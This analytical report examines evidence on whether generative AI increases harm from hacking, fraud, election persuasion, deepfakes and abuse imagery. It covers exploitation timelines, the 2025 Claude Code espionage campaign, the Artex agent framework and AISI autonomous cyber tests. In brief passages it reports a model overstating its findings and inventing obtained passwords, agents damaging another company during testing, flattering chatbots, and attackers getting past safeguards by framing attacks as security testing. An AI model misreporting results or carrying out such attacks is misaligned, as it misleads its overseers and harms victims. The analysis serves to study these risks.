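Estimates of how fast attackers now are vary by source. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates that the mean time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attackers started before there was a patch. At −7 days, even a company that installs every patch immediately is exposed for a week on average. Faster patching can shorten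 this exposure but can no longer remove it, which is the best candidate in the data for a change in the kind of risk.

The mean time from disclosure to exploitation can mislead, because a few flaws that spies exploited secretly for months before disclosure can pull it below zero. Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That average covers only 43 serious flaws, all of which attackers exploited. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, which include many older flaws, show much longer times (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

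| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to exploitation (Mandiant) | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) | Kutscher |
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation, serious flaws (Rapid7) | Not given | 3 days (July to September 2026) | Pogorelec |
| Median time from publication to listing as exploited (VulnCheck) | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (January to June 2026) | Infosecurity Magazine |
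| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 29% (2025) | 23% (January to June 2026) | Infosecurity Magazine |

The last row goes against the others. The share had risen from about 24% in 2024, so by this measure 2026 has so far been no worse than 2024. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 in the half-year, even as the number published kept growing.

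AI probably explains little of the long-term acceleration, because nearly all of the fall from 63 days that Mandiant measured had happened by 2024, when models were still poor at writing exploits. According to Pogorelec, only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 involved operational use of AI.

Further acceleration would hurt well-run organisations most, because the typical organisation has already lost the protection that patching once gave it. As a rough illustration, Verizon's figure of 43 days to patch and Rapid7's figure of three days to exploitation give an exposure of 40 days. If exploitation took three hours instead, that exposure would rise by only 7%, to almost 43 days. An organisation that patches within two days would go from no exposure to nearly two days of it.

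### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools, and by 11 August one of its researchers had found a way to exploit the weakness. The fix took two months because it required major changes to the language's core.

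PHP's developers released the patch on 21 October, a day early, because details had leaked. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* quotes him as saying there were hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon's sensors also caught attempts before the announcement, and that the company said it was unclear how the attackers had learned of the flaws.

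A weakness that experts had judged too complex to exploit became dangerous, which is a change from no risk to some risk. Exploitation attempts also began before anyone could install the patch, so $E$ was below zero for every website owner in the world. A simple count of attacks would not show either of these things. Attackers did not need AI to be this quick, though. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that in December 2025 they were trying to exploit another serious flaw within hours of its disclosure.

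The damage seems to have been small. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare had switched on firewall rules against the attacks about nine hours before the flaw was disclosed, and the PHP Foundation said a few days later that it had seen no successful exploitation. Amazon called the flaw "broadly exploited", but may have been counting attempts. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. Exposure is therefore a poor measure of harm, because other defences can still protect an unpatched website.

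The case also shows how faster attacks change the way companies handle patches. Large companies used to test a patch thoroughly before installing it, since a faulty patch can stop the business. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that they no longer have time. They now have to weigh, say, a 1% risk that the patch breaks something against an attack that could cost $50 million. He sees signs that attackers exploit flaws much sooner, but not that they exploit a larger share than the historical 5% or 6%.

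### Genuine evidence among convincing fakes

People can check only so many images and recordings. Once convincing fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

An invented example shows why even a careful viewer should be affected. Before seeing any video, a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the mayor took a bribe. If he did, there is a 10% chance that a convincing video of it appears. If he didn't, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody makes a convincing fake. Once a video appears, the probability that he took the bribe is

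$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.001} \approx 96\%$$

If fakes become so easy to make that the 0.1% rises to 5%, the same calculation gives 33%. The voter should then think the mayor is probably innocent, even if the video is genuine and no one has faked anything about him.

The probability of guilt given the video falls gradually as fakes become more common, unlike the sudden break in the queue, but the decision that depends on it changes abruptly. A council that would remove the mayor only if guilt were more likely than not would act on the video while the chance of a fake was below 2.5%, but not above that.

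Measured effects are smaller than this reasoning suggests. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report. It was largely ineffective against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media. But the experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was easy to make, so they cannot show whether video is still as persuasive. Even if it isn't, bank records and witnesses would still count against the mayor.

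### Defenders gain speed and scale too

One objection is that AI increases defenders' capacity as well as the number of attacks. If arrivals rise from 80 to 120 a day while AI doubles the security team's capacity from 100 to 200, the average time to resolution falls from 72 minutes to 18. If arrivals and capacity both grow tenfold, to 800 and 1,000, the team still gets faster. It passes its limit only if attacks grow sufficiently faster than its capacity.

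There is evidence of such growth among defenders, though much of that evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic also says that its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security tool. They could work faster than open-source maintainers mainly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer.

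Independent counts of attacks are also reassuring for now. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by mid-2026 attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity concluded that frontier models were so far more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find its flaws first.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Organisations themselves discovered 52% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43%, but the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Kutscher does not attribute either change to AI.

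In the longer term, defenders have another advantage, because they can check software before they release it. Daniel hopes that new programs will have fewer flaws from the start, so the surge of old flaws may be temporary. But an organisation that goes bankrupt in the meantime will not benefit from the better software.

Some organisations will also get less help than others. A patch protects only those who install it, and an attacker needs to find only one unpatched website. The October patch does not cover PHP 8.1 or older versions, so their users must upgrade or rely on other protection. The best tools have also been scarce. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it then added about 150 more. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but it means that a small charity or a rural hospital depends on its suppliers to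 use the model well and on its own staff to install the resulting fixes.

OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for organisations that protect essential services with few security resources, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports. This may help them find flaws, but it will help less with old machines that their owners can neither switch off nor afford to replace. The UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, has asked AI companies to help build defences that repair critical networks "at a speed and scale no human can match", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). He did not say that such defences exist yet.

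### What would show that a limit has been passed

A rise in attacks would not be enough to show that the kind of risk has changed, since a defence with spare capacity can absorb it. In a queue, the evidence would be resolution times that rise much faster than arrivals while staff and tools stay the same, and a backlog that remains after arrivals have fallen. Verizon's figures do not show such a rise in resolution times, because the median repair time rose by about a third while the number of flaw instances rose by 78%. Its annual totals cannot show whether a backlog remained after arrivals fell.

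If faster attacks have changed the kind of risk that patching addresses, successful break-ins should increase among organisations that install patches promptly. If they increase only among slower organisations, prompt patching still works. To attribute the increase to AI, an analyst would also need to find it in attacks where investigators have established that the attackers used AI, or show that it began soon after more capable models became available to criminals. None of the published figures on time to exploitation separates prompt organisations from slow ones.

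To test this view, researchers could repeat the survey experiments now that the video generators of 2026 are in the news. If a politician could now win back support by calling a genuine video fake, video would no longer give the protection it gave in the earlier experiments.

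## The view that the increase is smaller than the warnings suggest

Sceptics accept that criminals and propagandists use generative AI. They doubt that it has added much harm, because these people could already do most of the same things without it, and because writing a lie or a scam message was rarely the hard part. Their case is fairly strong for elections, unsettled for fraud, and weak for sexual imagery of children or of adults who did not consent.

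### Counting only the harm that AI adds

The sceptics' main tool is a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper is about open models, but the method works for other models too. Kapoor and colleagues also used it to grade seven earlier studies of misuse, including Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient).

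| Step | What an analyst has to establish about phishing | Did the 2023 study do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who sends the messages, and with what skills | Yes: unskilled attackers who leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm phishing does without the model | Partly: examples of successful scams, but no wider estimate |
| Existing defences | How much email services and operating systems already block | No |
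| Marginal risk | Whether the model helps attackers get past those defences | No |
| Ease of defence | What defenders could add, and how well it would work | Partly: some proposals, but no analysis of how robust defences are |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | No |

A later experiment fills some of these gaps. According to TechRadar's *The fake Rolex problem*, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on spear-phishing emails that AI produced without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, and the AI emails cost about four cents each. The AI click rate was 350% higher than the rate for generic phishing, which implies that about 12% of recipients clicked on the generic emails.

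The marginal risk therefore depends on what the attacker did before. A spy agency that already paid experts to write its emails gets no extra clicks but spends less. A criminal who used to send generic messages gets four and a half times as many clicks. Suppose he sends 10,000 emails to a company whose filters stop 99% of them, whoever wrote them. Of the 100 that arrive, staff click on 54 instead of 12. If the company's other protections make nine clicks in ten harmless, the number of successful attacks rises from about one to about five. The two layers of defence keep that number small, but it still more than quadruples.

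Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. They added that this left those studies insufficient to demonstrate a higher marginal risk, but did not make them wrong. Both sceptics and their opponents can forget that the marginal risk may be above zero even when no one has estimated it.

They also applied the steps to two harms, and the results show that the method can give cause for alarm as well as reassurance. For finding software flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, since attackers had long had other tools and no one had shown that criminals were using open models for this purpose. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. By November 2026 the NCSC was describing criminals who combined hacking frameworks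 with cheap open models, so an analyst would have to redo the assessment. For sexual images of real people altered without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable and the available defences poor.

The method cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of, as its designers acknowledged, because an analyst has to start by naming a threat. It is well suited to checking whether AI amplifies phishing, but a low score on every listed threat would give no information about an unlisted one.

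### Writing is cheap, but reaching people is not

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the best-known sceptical argument about false news, which is that demand limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them, and a small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people accounted for most of the consumption. These people already had enough false stories to read, and a model that writes ten times as many would not give them more time to read or change their tastes.

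They made a similar argument about quality. People who mostly read a handful of mainstream outlets will not notice that false stories elsewhere have become more polished. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of false stories by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable ones for misinformation to gain more overall. Tailoring messages to individuals did not remove the cost of reaching the right people, and studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects at best.

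The three researchers pointed out that most of this evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them, which was reasonable in 2023. But a chatbot, unlike an article, can answer the particular doubt that stops someone from believing it, and the argument about unread articles does not cover this case.

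In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the idea of bottlenecks to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI affects society only when people put it to use, which takes time and gives institutions many chances to intervene. The word does not imply that AI is minor, since they compare it to electricity.

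In their phishing example, an attacker might use a model to scan social media profiles, pick out employees who reveal a lot about themselves, and write each a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or theft. Training models to refuse harmful requests is therefore a weak defence. Email filters, browser warnings and operating-system security work better, because they act where the attack happens and do not depend on who wrote the text. The NCSC recommends similar defences, so the disagreement is mostly about how much harm to expect and only partly about which defences to use.

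Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that these bottlenecks hold back AI's good and bad effects alike, for decades rather than months or years. His argument is less convincing for crime than for the economy. A hospital that adopts AI has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and worry about being sued. A fraudster has none of these problems and loses little time if the tool fails. The UK government's assessors expected criminals to adopt generative AI as quickly as everyone else, which would be much faster than most hospitals.

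In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They argued that a system that followed its instructions without common sense would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with more. The attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction, since OpenAI's agents failed during testing, but the test itself damaged another company.

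Their later writing is more cautious about social effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that widely predicted risks such as election manipulation had "not materialized", but that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users had surprised most observers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected defence. Their call for more resilience suggests that they do not consider the dangers trivial. The legal review site Jotwell notes that the argument for AI as normal technology does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so a legislator can accept that argument and still want such laws.

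### The elections of 2024

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on how generative AI affected elections in 2024, when a large part of the world voted. They concluded that the large effects many people expected did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. They argue that this is partly because mass persuasion is difficult for anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from individual cases. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes a December 2024 study of 78 election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. A sample like this can show what known fakes were for and whether someone could have made them without AI, but not how many fakes went unrecognised. The most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. Counting fakes also doesn't measure how many people saw them or whether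 they changed votes, so a fake that a million people believed counts the same as one that nobody watched, although it matters more.

The absence of a visible effect supports the sceptics, because people had warned of upheaval, and an AI campaign that moved a national vote by ten points would have been hard to miss. It does not rule out small effects. A shift of half a point can decide a close election, but it would have been easy to miss because opinion polls are often wrong by more than that. The evidence also mostly concerns fake content that was published openly, whereas by 2026 campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

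### How persuasive AI is in a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such conversations. The team, based mainly at Oxford University and AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the team could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

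| Human persuaders | Help they received | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Choice of issues, about eight hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

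Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose by about one point, which could have been due to chance, and the AI still scored 4.1 points higher.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. These limits cut the factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. So the AI's persuasive advantage seems to have come mostly from speed and volume, much as the 2023 assessors would have expected. The accuracy of the claims mattered less than their number, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things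 up when more of its claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI was better at persuasion than people who do it for a living, which is awkward for sceptics who expected it to add little because persuasion is hard. The results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy involves no sacrifice and giving away part of a £1 bonus involves very little, so neither tests whether AI would be better at persuading someone to hand over their savings.

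### From one conversation to an electorate

An effect on people who have a conversation becomes an effect on a population only if enough of them have it and if the effect lasts. The average shift across an electorate on the day of voting is roughly

$$S = r \times e \times k$$

where $r$ is the share of voters who have the conversation, $e$ the immediate effect on each of them, and $k$ the fraction of that effect that remains when they vote.

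Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, to measure how much of the effect remained. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

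If a campaign persuades 2% of voters to chat with its AI for 15 minutes several months before an election, and their views shift by an average of 1.9 points on the 100-point scale, the average shift across all voters is about 0.04 points. If the conversations all take place the day before the vote, it is about 0.26 points. These figures measure opinions about a policy, and many people change those without changing their vote.

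The marginal effect may be even smaller. The AI adds the full 1.9 points only if it reaches people whom no canvasser would have contacted. If it replaces a human canvasser who would have spoken to the same people, it adds just the difference between their effects, which was 1.5 points after several months. A rival campaign using the same model might cancel most of the gain in either case.

The 2% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. The experiments cannot supply the true figure because the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can close the window. The sceptics' point about distribution is strongest here. The people hardest to reach may also respond differently from those who volunteer for surveys.

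The companies that run general-purpose chatbots do not have this problem. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to their models every week, sometimes about politics, and no campaign could assemble an audience like that. If half of an electorate had one such conversation with a model that argued for one side, the same calculation would give an effect of almost a full point several months later. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That influence would avoid the bottleneck that the argument from demand relies on, and it cannot be predicted from the 2024 elections.

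### Fraud needs only a few victims

Even Simon, Altay and Mercier did not extend their argument to fraud, and they worried that alarm about misinformation might distract people from scams and identity theft. A fraudster can succeed by deceiving a few of the people he contacts, whereas a propagandist has to change many minds to alter an election. The fraudster also does not need his victims to want the messages he sends.

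Lower costs therefore matter more for fraud than for propaganda. If each email costs four cents, a criminal who takes $1,000 from each victim needs one success in 25,000 emails to break even. If each email takes $4 worth of a person's time, he needs one in 250. Many potential victims would fall for the scam at rates between those two, so they were once not worth the effort of a personal email. Heiding's team calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

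A sceptic would reply that writing is only one of a criminal's costs. The criminal also needs email accounts that filters have not yet blocked and a way to move stolen money before a bank freezes it. If these cost $2 per attempt, cutting the cost of writing a hundredfold, from $4 to $0.04, cuts the total only about threefold, from $6 to $2.04. AI may lower some of the other costs too, but good writing alone is not enough to open a bank account.

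The phishing experiment measured clicks, not losses, so it does not show how much more money people lose. An annual total of reported fraud losses does measure money, but it combines every cause of fraud and leaves out victims who are too ashamed to report. The sceptics are right that a rising total does not prove that AI is responsible, but it does not show that AI's contribution is small either.

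### Abuse imagery harms people without a large audience

The argument from demand fails most clearly for sexual imagery, because the harm does not depend on how many people see it. An altered image can harm the person it depicts if a single classmate has it, or if a blackmailer threatens to send it to one relative. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the problem is older than current models. Before those models existed, one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it easier for people without technical skill to target a particular person, and nobody can recall these models, since many run on an ordinary laptop.

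Of the seven studies they graded, only one completed all six steps. In it, Thiel and colleagues examined online forums for sharing child sexual abuse material in 2023 and found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material. Most of those images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

The figure supports the sceptics only on the size of the problem in 2023, early in the spread of open image models. Because it is a share, it could stay below 1% while the number of generated images grew, if other material grew as fast. It covers forums the researchers could examine, not private exchanges. It also depends on the researchers recognising generated images, which becomes harder as models improve.

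A small share can also do harm beyond the images themselves. The researchers warned that offenders could create new images of children already abused, and that police and moderators would have to search through more and more realistic fakes to find children who needed rescuing. An offender with genuine material could claim it was generated. The marginal risk includes the time investigators lose, which a count of images doesn't measure.

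### Why attribution is hard

Marginal harm is a difference between two quantities,

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with AI}} - H_{\text{without AI}}$$

and nobody ever observes the second one, because the same year does not happen twice. Even the first is difficult to measure for most crimes. A victim who loses money to a caller seldom learns whether the voice was synthetic or whether a model wrote the script. Abuse imagery is a partial exception, since investigators can examine the product itself.

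Official statistics can differ widely from criminals' actual use of AI. In a hypothetical country with 10,000 frauds a year, criminals use AI in 3,000, but victims or police recognise it in only one in ten of those, so official statistics attribute 300 frauds, or 3% of the total, to AI. The next year, after a publicity campaign, victims or police recognise it in one in five. The official figure doubles to 600, although criminals still use AI in 3,000 frauds.

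Even the true figure of 3,000 overstates the harm AI added. If 2,400 of those frauds would have succeeded with an ordinary phone call or a badly written email, AI added 600. Official statistics can therefore be wrong in both directions at once. They miss frauds in which people didn't notice AI was involved, and they include frauds that would have succeeded without it. In the second year the two errors happen to cancel, but no one could tell that from the statistics.

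Time alone may not make harms easier to trace to their causes, as social media shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts social media with transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product. People have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but research on their effects remains inconclusive. Lost trust and shifts in political opinion are likely to be similarly hard to trace, unlike bank transfers, which leave a record.

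AI's role in fraud could be measured better. Each year, investigators could take a random sample of reported cases and apply the same tests to recordings, messages and seized computers to establish whether criminals had used AI. This would reduce errors caused by changing publicity and by victims who don't realize AI was used, but not errors caused by unreported cases. To estimate what would have happened without AI, researchers would also need a comparison, such as scams in languages in which models became fluent at different times. If losses rose first among speakers of the languages in which models became fluent first, and other explanations did not fit the same order, AI would be a likely cause.

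## Does AI let people carry out attacks they could not carry out before?

If AI only saves skilled attackers time, the same people do more of what they already did, which supports the view that AI mainly strengthens familiar threats. If it supplies skills that people lack, then people who could not cause a known harm before can now cause it.

In a hypothetical case, an expert hacker needs 40 hours to break into a certain type of network. AI cuts this to eight, so she can attack five networks in the time that one used to take. A novice who could never break in before now succeeds in one attempt in 20 with the same AI. The expert is still far more dangerous than any one novice, but a country may have a few hundred such experts and a hundred thousand such novices, and its police have no reason to watch the novices.

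A novice's successful attack with AI is evidence of a new ability only if the novice could not have done as well with a rented attack kit. Investigators can rarely tell, because they often do not know who the attacker was. Researchers can make a similar comparison by giving some novices AI and others only ordinary internet resources. The best experiment of this kind is in laboratory biology. For hacking, most of the evidence comes from real attacks and from tests in which models work alone.

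Government forecasters expected hacking to keep requiring skilled people. Annex B, the UK's 2023 assessment, called full automation unlikely by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely by 2027 and that such attacks would still need skilled people. It also expected skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on existing models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices, hackers for hire and political activists gather information and cause disruption. In that case, much of the skill that novices lack would come from other people, and AI would make it cheaper to turn that skill into tools for sale.

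### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, four months after the NCSC's forecast, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on the company's own programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

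In its disclosure, Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents, and decided when to move to the next stage and what data to take.

If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, a team limited by its own working hours can run five to ten times as many operations. But the campaign may still have required skilled people, because the work left to them may have been the hardest part. They also had to notice the model's mistakes. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A novice might believe such claims, which an experienced operator would know to check.

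Outside experts complained mainly that they could not verify Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims or publish any technical traces that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that attackers use AI well.

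Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on how the work is measured. An agent that runs thousands of routine scans could account for most of the commands while people make most of the decisions about whom to attack and when to stop.

A less publicized case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, is more relevant to the question. A UK-based seller was offering ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but seemed unable to write or repair its more complex parts without Claude. Claude appears to have supplied a skill the seller lacked. The evidence is thin, however, because Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from what it could observe and did not show that any buyer had used the ransomware successfully. Criminals had been renting out ready-made ransomware for years, so the seller could probably have joined the trade without AI, but as a customer rather than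 a supplier.

### The agent frameworks of autumn 2026

The NCSC had expected skilled people to package tools for others, and by the autumn of 2026 such tools were in wide use. The best known was Artex, a framework that connects AI agents to hacking tools, which the NCSC singled out in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that a user called "Autumn-27" published it in July for authorised security testing. Its creator took it down in October because people were abusing it, but copies survived, along with a commercial edition. According to an FBI notice of 13 November, attackers had been using it since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

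iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* quotes the FBI as saying that Artex enables "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. The published cases support the claim about several targets better than the claim about expertise.

| Target | Known result | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | Attackers got into at least nine | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group |
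| Customers of the backup service ConnectWise | Attempts on more than 2,250 customer systems, at least 162 of them successful | Storm-0940, a group aligned with China |
| Three South Korean banks | Exposure of personal data on about 67,000 people | A Chinese speaker of unknown skill |
| More than 90 organisations | Theft of about 8.2 million records | A South Korean gang, with seven suspects under arrest |
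| The European Commission | Several applications offline | Unknown |

State espionage groups carried out the first two campaigns in the table. They already had the skill, but AI let them attack more targets. Vapor Panda got into fewer than one in 20 of its targets, so a team with the same success rate that had time to attack only 20 organisations would have broken into about one. Some accounts describe the ConnectWise figure of 2,250 as the number of systems accessed, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that it is the number of attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

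The South Korean gang could be a better test of the FBI's claim. Prosecutors will presumably examine what the seven suspects did before Artex existed. If the suspects had no hacking history or training, the 90 victims would be strong evidence that newcomers are committing an existing type of crime. If they were experienced criminals, the case belongs with those of the espionage groups.

The public may learn little about an AI attack even when the victim is as prominent as the European Commission. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the Commission detected an attack on 22 October and acknowledged it on 19 November, after Politico had broken the story. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, but would not name the tool or the attackers.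 Politico reported that the EU's own cyber response team had identified Artex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*, the systems staff use for payslips and medical reimbursements were among those that went offline. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting the staff as a whole, and Regnier knew of no ransom demand, but the investigation was still open. These reports are good evidence that someone used AI to attack a major institution, but they don't show whether the attacker needed AI to do it.

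RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) lists separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and a British ministry that autumn.

Unlike the FBI, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, attributed the growing danger to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. But he was writing about the discovery of previously unknown flaws at scale. Artex users mostly look for neglected systems and exposed passwords, which takes persistence more than insight. With an agent's help, a novice could plausibly do that long before they could do the research Whitehouse described.

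These attackers can get access to a model easily. Artex has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards when users presented the work as security testing. Some attackers avoided paying by using other people's access keys to commercial models. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for these keys, which the attackers then used to run more searches. Amazon could not confirm the agents' reports of success elsewhere. Claude had reported successes that never happened in 2025, so investigators should be wary of counting victims from an agent's own records.

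### Tests of models working alone

AISI's experiments avoid the problem of the unknown attacker because no person helps the model. In one set of exercises, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then calculates the model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes four times out of five. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes.

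If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports two estimates of the doubling time $d$. In November 2025, AISI estimated eight months, which means the horizon nearly triples in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. Leaving out any single model kept the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar rate.

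Two models then did much better than either estimate implied. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Yet by May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Claude Mythos Preview completed every exercise in the set that would take an expert eight hours or more. Because there were only six such exercises, and AISI had few timings of real experts for them, it left open whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, to keep the results comparable over time, so the horizons understate what the models could do with a higher limit.

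AISI's simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, come closer to a real intrusion because a model has to plan and carry out a long series of actions. The best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps.

| Range | Type of network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, no active defence | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Small, no active defence | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
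| Cooling Tower | Small, no active defence | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 attempts |
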